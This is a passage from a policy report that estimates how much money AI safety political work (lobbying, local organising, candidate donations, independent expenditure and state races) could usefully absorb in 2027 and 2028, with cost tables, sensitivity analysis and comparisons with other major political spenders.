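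Organising constituents needs fewer people with Washington experience than lobbying does, so it could probably grow faster. One organiser in each of 100 districts, at $120,000 each including expenses, would cost $12 million a year. An organiser would need perhaps a year to build a local group that a legislator took seriously. There is little research on whether contact from constituents changes legislators' behaviour, so it would make sense to try organisers in 20 districts and compare them with similar districts that have none before paying for 100.

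Multi-year pledges can help almost immediately. A senior aide who earns a good salary elsewhere has little reason to join a group with six months of cash, especially after watching the Center for AI Policy close. A three-year pledge for one senior person and two junior staff would cost $2.4 million, so ten teams would need $24 million in commitments but only $8 million in the first year. Leicht suggests donors announce what they would fund before they can sell their shares, so founders can start recruiting earlier. Established philanthropies could pay the first salaries until those donors can sell.

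Fellowships take longer, because a programme needs about a year to choose people and place them in congressional offices, and most fellows would need five to ten years to become senior operatives. But a fellow in a legislator's office adds to the office's own time (h in the earlier formula), so the office can also use more outside help. If each of the 50 key offices had one fellow who spent 20 hours a week on AI, h would triple. At $150,000 per fellow, that would cost $7.5 million a year. Some offices would turn the fellows down, and the rest might give them other work.

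New organisations probably need one or two years to earn a reputation. If they hire their leaders from existing groups, the field gains offices and fundraising appeals but no senior people. New organisations help the field use more money when they attract people who would never have joined those groups, such as a Republican operative who wants strict rules for advanced AI but dislikes most other regulation of technology. A group that began hiring in January 2027 would have about a year before the presidential primaries, which is enough time to meet the campaigns' policy staff but not much time to recover from a bad first hire.

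## Estimating the annual ceiling

Most inputs to the annual ceiling are guesses. Published dollar estimates of how much AI safety politics could absorb are hard to find, so the totals in the next table are this report's own calculations. They cover 2028, when voters elect a president and Congress, and 2027, which has no regular federal elections.

### Inputs and totals

For hard money, the estimate splits the $7,000 cap evenly between the two years. The central case has 500 donors, equal to about 9% of Anthropic's staff, which KSL puts at 5,300. Only about 70 employees had given by March 2026.

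The central case assumes 25 decisive races in 2028, with $5 million of useful independent expenditure in each. Some of these races would exist only because a group recruited a candidate. In 2027, the independent expenditure rows cover finding those candidates and introducing them to donors and local activists. State spending in 2028 would go mostly to legislative races, because Utah is the only one of the six most important AI states that elects a governor that year.

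The lobbying rows start with the 25 three-person teams assumed earlier and apply annual growth of 15%, 35% or 60%. Bill campaigns consist of advertising and organising in the weeks before a vote, mostly in state capitals.

| Dollar figures in millions | 2028 low | 2028 central | 2028 high | 2027 low | 2027 central | 2027 high | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing donors | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | Assumed |
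| Candidates each supports | 5 | 10 | 17 | 5 | 10 | 17 | Assumed; 17 is Public First's number in 2026 |
| Gift per candidate | 0.0035 | 0.0035 | 0.0035 | 0.0035 | 0.0035 | 0.0035 | Cap sourced, yearly split assumed |
| Hard money | 3.5 | 17.5 | 59.5 | 3.5 | 17.5 | 59.5 | Product |
| Decisive races, or recruits in 2027 | 10 | 25 | 40 | 5 | 15 | 25 | Assumed, from the 2026 count |
| Useful dollars per race | 2 | 5 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | Assumed |
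| Independent expenditure and recruiting | 20 | 125 | 400 | 1 | 7.5 | 25 | Product |
| State races | 10 | 30 | 40 | 5 | 10 | 20 | Assumed |
| Useful dollars per state race | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | Assumed |
| State elections | 2 | 15 | 40 | 1 | 5 | 20 | Product |
| Lobbying teams | 33 | 45 | 64 | 29 | 34 | 40 | Assumed |
| Full cost per team | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Assumed, senior pay partly sourced |
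| Lobbying | 26.4 | 36 | 51.2 | 23.2 | 27.2 | 32 | Product |
| Local organisers | 20 | 100 | 200 | 10 | 20 | 100 | Assumed |
| Full cost per organiser | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | Assumed |
| Organising | 2.4 | 12 | 24 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 12 | Product |
| Bill campaigns | 2 | 5 | 8 | 3 | 8 | 12 | Assumed |
| Cost per campaign | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Assumed |
| Bill campaigns in total | 2 | 10 | 24 | 3 | 16 | 36 | Product |
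| Annual ceiling | 56 | 216 | 599 | 33 | 76 | 185 | Sum |

In the central case, AI safety politics can usefully absorb about $76 million in 2027 and $216 million in 2028. The low and high totals are less likely than they look, because every input would have to be low, or every input high, at the same time.

The table probably overstates the 2028 total somewhat, because hard money can replace some super PAC money. In the central case, ten candidates each get $1.75 million in hard money for their primaries. If each of those dollars replaced two super PAC dollars, the total would fall by $35 million, to about $180 million.

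### Which inputs matter most

The next table shows the totals, in millions of dollars, when one input at a time is halved or doubled and the rest stay at their central values.

| Input | 2028, halved | 2028, doubled | 2027, halved | 2027, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive races, or useful dollars per race | 153 | 341 | 72 | 83 |
| Willing donors, or candidates per donor | 207 | 233 | 67 | 93 |
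| State races | 208 | 231 | 73 | 81 |
| Lobbying teams | 198 | 252 | 62 | 103 |
| Local organisers | 210 | 228 | 74 | 78 |
| Bill campaigns | 211 | 226 | 68 | 92 |

With any single change, the 2028 total stays between $153 million and $341 million, and the 2027 total stays between $62 million and $103 million. A fair working range is therefore $150 million to $350 million for an election year like 2028, and $60 million to $100 million for a year like 2027.

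The model multiplies the number of decisive races by the useful dollars per race, so the two have equal effects on the 2028 ceiling. The dollars per race matter more in practice because much less is known about them, whereas researchers can at least list the close races and check what the candidates have said about AI. The $5 million figure assumes a seat worth about $19 million to donors and uses the quicker of the two invented response curves for a primary. On the slower curve, the same seat would justify spending almost $18 million if the race stayed tied. That change alone would raise the 2028 ceiling to about $530 million, though the slower curve probably overstates the effect of advertising.

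The ceiling for 2027 depends most on the number of lobbying teams. Doubling that number would require 68 senior people, and the field could probably find only 34 that year, so donors can't double it just by offering more money.

### How the funding bar moves the ceiling

The $19 million seat value also depends on how much a donor is willing to pay for a given amount of good. Zach Stein-Perlman writes in *Stop asking “how good is this” to decide between donation opportunities* that his team advises donors using funding bars of roughly $700 million per 1% improvement of the future for direct political donations in the United States and $3 billion for charities. These are maximum prices, so the lower figure is the stricter bar. A $7 million political opportunity has to improve the future by at least 0.01% to qualify, while a charity seeking the same amount needs less than a quarter of that improvement.

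If both bars are right, the last political dollar does about 4.3 times as much good as the last charitable dollar. But because of the tax rules, a donor in the top bracket can give a charity about $2.40 in shares for the same personal cost as $1 to a super PAC, which cuts the advantage to about 1.8 times. If Anthropic also matches the charitable gift at $2.30 per dollar, the charity receives about $8 and is the better choice. The political bar is most relevant to people with cash or shares that no employer will match.

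Stein-Perlman says donors should mostly not ask which of his team's recommendations is best. If the team does its job, it directs money to each opportunity until the next dollar only just meets its funding bar, so one more gift does the same good wherever it goes. The main exceptions are capped gifts. He thinks a donor's first $50,000 or so each year is worth substantially more than the rest, because it can go to candidates who need many donors rather than one rich one. The central case for hard money is a little lower, at $35,000 per donor per year.

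His team usually sets a fundraising target for a candidate and stops recommending the candidate once donors have met it. Sometimes it collects pledges and then asks only some of the pledgers to pay, so that small donors can keep their money for other capped gifts. Eric Neyman adds in a comment that nearly every fundraiser has a target, and that the exceptions are so good that the available donors can't fully fund them. But targets work only if the people asking for money respect them. One small donor replied that someone connected to the effort had pushed for a last-minute gift without mentioning that the campaign had already raised a great deal.

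The bars are judgements, and nobody can observe whether a gift improved the future by 0.01%. To compare a gift with the bar, the team has to guess how much the gift would change a candidate's chance of winning, what the winner would do to AI law, how much that law would reduce the danger, and how much other money will arrive. The published figures date from when Alex Bores was still a candidate, several months before Anthropic's shares began trading.

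They are still useful for showing how much the ceiling changes with what donors will pay. If donors will pay $700 million for a 1% improvement in the future, a seat worth $19 million to them improves it by about 0.027%. The next table keeps that improvement fixed and varies what donors will pay for it. It uses the earlier stopping rule for a tied primary, x* ≈ 0.32V − 1, where V is the value of the seat in millions of dollars, and leaves the other channels at their central values.

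| Most a donor will pay for a 1% improvement | Value of the seat | Useful spending per race | 2028 ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| $350m | $9m | $2m | $141m |
| $700m | $19m | $5m | $216m |
| $1.4bn | $38m | $11m | $366m |
| $3bn | $80m | $25m | $708m |

On these assumptions, donors would have to spend about $700 million in 2028 before the last political dollar did no more good than the last charitable one. This figure is generous because 25 races wouldn't all stay tied while one side spent $25 million on each. It also depends heavily on the 0.027%, which nobody can check. If a champion's seat improved the future by only 0.01%, it would be worth $7 million at the stricter bar, and spending should stop at little more than $1 million.

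### What other large interests spend

Several groups spent as much on the 2026 midterms as AI safety politics could usefully absorb in the central case, or far more. The figures for Public First and Fairshake come from NDTV Profit. The AIPAC figure combines spending by the group and its super PAC, and is The Intercept's count, as reported in The New Arab's *AIPAC hails US midterm wins despite costly election defeats*.

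| Spender | Spending on 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | $63m | 10 of its 17 candidates won |
| AIPAC and its super PAC | $120m | Its most heavily backed candidate lost |
| Fairshake | $166m | Won 10 of its 18 competitive races |
| MAGA Inc., Donald Trump's super PAC | $471m | Republicans lost both chambers |
| Elon Musk | $486m | 2 of his 40 main candidates won |

The rows can overlap because committees pass money to each other. Leading the Future's main committee had paid out $52 million by mid-October, and Libnanews' *Demokratisches Primat von 2028* notes that $47 million of this went to other committees.

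The election part of the central estimate for 2028 is about $158 million, two and a half times what Public First spent and slightly less than Fairshake's total. That would be large but not unprecedented. The high estimate for hard money is harder to believe, because AI safety donors would have to give $119 million over two years with a donor network that barely existed in 2025. By comparison, AIPAC says its members gave more than $90 million directly to candidates in this cycle, according to HR NEWS's *AIPAC Isn't Retreating* (2026).

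The US Chamber of Commerce and the National Association of Realtors usually spend the most on federal lobbying, each reporting tens of millions of dollars a year. The central estimate for AI safety lobbying and organising in 2028, $48 million, would be a similar amount. Some of that work wouldn't count as lobbying in federal filings, but a young movement planning to spend on this scale should at least check whether it has enough work for people to do.

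These totals show how much can be spent, not how much of the spending was useful. Television stations will sell a group airtime even if its next advertisement changes no votes. Musk's total comes from Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates* (2026), which adds $41 million of late gifts to earlier counts of about $445 million. At least $215 million of it supported Ken Paxton, who got just under 43% of the vote in Texas. Musk later said that "if I could rewind the clock, I would have spent less money." MAGA Inc. spent $171 million, more than a third of its total for the year, after 14 October, when airtime was most expensive. It had $3.5 million left on 23 November, according to its *FEC Form 3X* (2026).

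The defeats also don't prove that the money was wasted. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026) found that 44% of the $3.2 billion of outside spending in decided general elections backed the winner. The share was 3% for the main Republican Senate super PAC and 100% for its Democratic counterpart. Democrats won nearly everywhere, so each group's score mostly reflects which party it supported.

### Reasons to expect a higher ceiling

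The 2028 presidential race may be the model's largest omission. A president can sign or veto an AI bill and direct the agencies that would enforce it, and candidates will start choosing their positions in 2027. Even modest donations could matter then. A nonprofit that supports Kentucky governor Andy Beshear, a likely Democratic candidate, received $892,550 in 2025, with no single gift above $100,000, according to WKMS's *As he eyes presidential run, Beshear’s dark money group reports $892K haul* (2026). If ten presidential hopefuls had policy groups that could each use $2 million for work on AI, the central total for 2027 would rise from $76 million to $96 million.

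Spending more openly on Democratic candidates has become harder. The Democratic National Committee now requires candidates in its 2028 primary debates to sign a pledge to denounce spending by super PACs or 501(c)(4)s that supports them or opposes their rivals. The party can't stop these groups from advertising, but a candidate who has to reject an AI safety group in public may be slower to adopt its ideas. Libnanews reports that the rule exempts ads that are only about an issue. A donor could therefore pay for ads about AI in the early primary states, perhaps $10 million in each of four.

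Party committees could also take about $13 million a year from 100 donors who each gave one party the maximum. Donors can't direct that money to candidates who care about AI, but it might buy goodwill with party leaders, who influence which bills reach a vote.

Public First plans to use some of this extra room. According to a memo described in iXBT's *Anthropic готовит политическую кампанию против Big Tech перед выборами в США*, the group wants AI to be a leading issue in 2028 and plans to work on races for president, Congress, governor, state attorney general and state legislature. Its goals for 2027 include a federal AI law that leaves states free to make their own rules. The attorney general races are a promising addition because those officials enforce state law and advertising seems to move more votes in their elections than in better-known ones. Ten such races at $2 million each would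 cost $20 million.

Long-term public persuasion could absorb the most. At $25 per thousand impressions, showing one message ten times to each of about 260 million American adults would cost $65 million. But campaign advertising can lose its effect within a week, so a donor would first need evidence that the effect of a message about AI lasts longer. Riccardi, in *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028*, reports that Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group that spent $6.5 million on the midterms, is starting with $1.1 million of research into how to talk to voters about AI. Research on that scale makes sense before a national campaign. Most voters already favour regulation, so the campaign would have to make them care more about AI or keep them caring.

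If the early-state campaigns, the party gifts, the attorney general races and the national advertising all proved worthwhile, they would add about $138 million and bring the 2028 total to around $354 million, close to the top of the working range.

### Reasons to expect a lower one

In many of the 25 decisive races, the better candidate would only be a friendly vote. Champions are much rarer, and by a strict count only six races in 2026 had a candidate worth $5 million of independent spending. If the same were true in 2028, the central total would fall from $216 million to about $120 million.

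Leicht thinks political money does most of its good by getting politicians to care about AI safety, which requires a message that suits them and enough support to keep them committed. He expects returns to fall once a group has convinced a presidential candidate and a handful of legislators, because more money then goes mainly into winning elections, which he considers a poor use of it. He adds that AI safety groups can hardly claim that public opinion will defeat Leading the Future's money while expecting their own money to work. This objection is fair, but it applies less to spending that helps voters learn a candidate's position on AI.

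Opponents may also spend more in response. Leading the Future has about $30 million in its accounts, according to iXBT, enough for three or four attacks the size of the one on Bores. It couldn't contest 25 races at that level unless its donors gave again, but large AI safety spending might persuade them to.

Donors can face retaliation too. Some Democrats in Congress have promised to investigate Trump's allies and restrain Musk's businesses. An Anthropic founder who spent $100 million on one party's candidates would give the other party a reason to treat Anthropic similarly, which would also hurt the company's staff and shareholders.

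Spending can also damage the cause it is meant to help. HR NEWS reports that opponents in Democratic primaries used AIPAC's name against the candidates it supported. In October 2026 the group said it would stop endorsing candidates and giving to them from its PAC. The comparison is imperfect because many Democratic voters had come to oppose AIPAC's position, while AI safety is popular. But voters who like regulation may still dislike learning that AI millionaires paid for the advertisements, and Bores's opponents evidently hoped they would.

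The stopping rule can include this harm. If each extra dollar does h of damage elsewhere, donors should stop where

v′(x) − h = b

so harm raises the return that the next dollar has to earn. Suppose each dollar of independent spending did as much damage as the bar requires it to do good. That would have the same effect as doubling the bar, and useful spending per race would fall from $5 million to $2 million. With 25 races, the 2028 ceiling would be about $141 million. With six, it would be about $103 million, and most of that would be staff, hard money and state work.

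### How much money is coming

Even the high estimate is tiny compared with the wealth that AI donors are expected to give away. In *The third wave of American philanthropy*, Ransohoff (2026) estimated $37 billion a year by adding three pools of money and assuming that donors spend 10% of the total annually.

| Pool | Calculation in May 2026 | Assets |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of an $850bn company | $220bn |
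| Anthropic's founders | 80% of a 13% stake in a $900bn company | $90bn |
| Anthropic's staff | Pledges and company match | $60bn |
| Total | | $370bn |

The 10% annual rate is a compromise between the payout rates Ransohoff gives for foundations (5% to 9%) and donor-advised funds (20% to 25%). If the companies doubled in value and donors spent 15% a year, the annual flow would be closer to $100 billion. But wealthy donors in the past gave away only 1% to 1.5% a year, according to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, and at that rate $370 billion would produce $4 billion to $6 billion a year.

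In an interview (Smith 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*), Alexander Berger, who runs the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, used a figure of about $40 billion a year. He was describing what would happen if donors spent as fast as Ransohoff assumed, so this isn't a second estimate. He also said his organisation had "basically no idea" how much of the money it would handle.

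The central ceiling for 2028 is about 0.6% of Ransohoff's $37 billion, and the high ceiling is 1.6%. But very little of that $37 billion could go to a super PAC, because nearly three-fifths of it belongs to the OpenAI Foundation and most of the rest is for charity. The roughly $28 billion that Anthropic's founders have not pledged is a better comparison. If they spent 1% of it on politics each year, that would be $280 million, more than the central ceiling for 2028 and nearly four times the one for 2027.

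So far they have given nothing like that, and they may never want to. But money will probably be scarce only while the people who have it are unwilling to give it to politics or unable to sell their shares. Once even two or three founders decide to spend heavily, the limits will be the available races, candidates and staff. Ransohoff expects something similar for philanthropy in general. She thinks American nonprofits could handle another $50 billion a year, but doubts there are yet $50 billion worth of projects these donors would find compelling.

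### Saving for later elections

Donors who have more than politics can use in one year don't have to spend it all. Suppose a fund grows by a factor of 1 + g between 2028 and 2030, and s is the chance that elections in 2030 can still affect the AI decisions that matter. A dollar saved is then worth

(1 + g) × s × (marginal return in 2030)

If g is 10% and s is 70%, that comes to 77% of the 2030 return. A donor who expects the last dollar in 2030 to just meet the funding bar should keep spending in 2028 until the next dollar is worth 77% of the bar. In the tied primary, that raises useful spending from $5 million to about $6.8 million. Donors should spend more now if they expect the main decisions to come before 2030, and save more if they expect the field to have many more good candidates by then.

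Donors can postpone some kinds of spending more easily than others. Contribution caps apply to each election, so a donor who skips a candidate's 2028 primary can't give double in 2030. Hiring is also hard to postpone, because a senior person whom a group fails to recruit in 2027 can't train anyone in 2028. Donors should therefore fund capped gifts and staff fully every year and save mainly by holding back advertising money, since a group can expand its advertising quickly when a good race appears.

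At the central estimates, AI safety politics could use about $291 million across 2027 and 2028. A group of donors with $1 billion for politics could spend at that rate for three two-year cycles and have some left over, even if the fund earned nothing. They should probably sell shares early, because a six-year political plan shouldn't depend on one AI company's share price.

The donors would also have to decide who holds the savings. If a super PAC holds them, legislators can see from public filings that the group is able to defend its allies, and no donor can take the money back after an argument. Savings that the donors keep would not deter opponents, but they could still go to charity if politics works less well than the donors hoped. It is sensible for the super PAC to hold the $24 million to $40 million needed to answer a few attacks like the one on Bores, and the donors should keep the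 rest.
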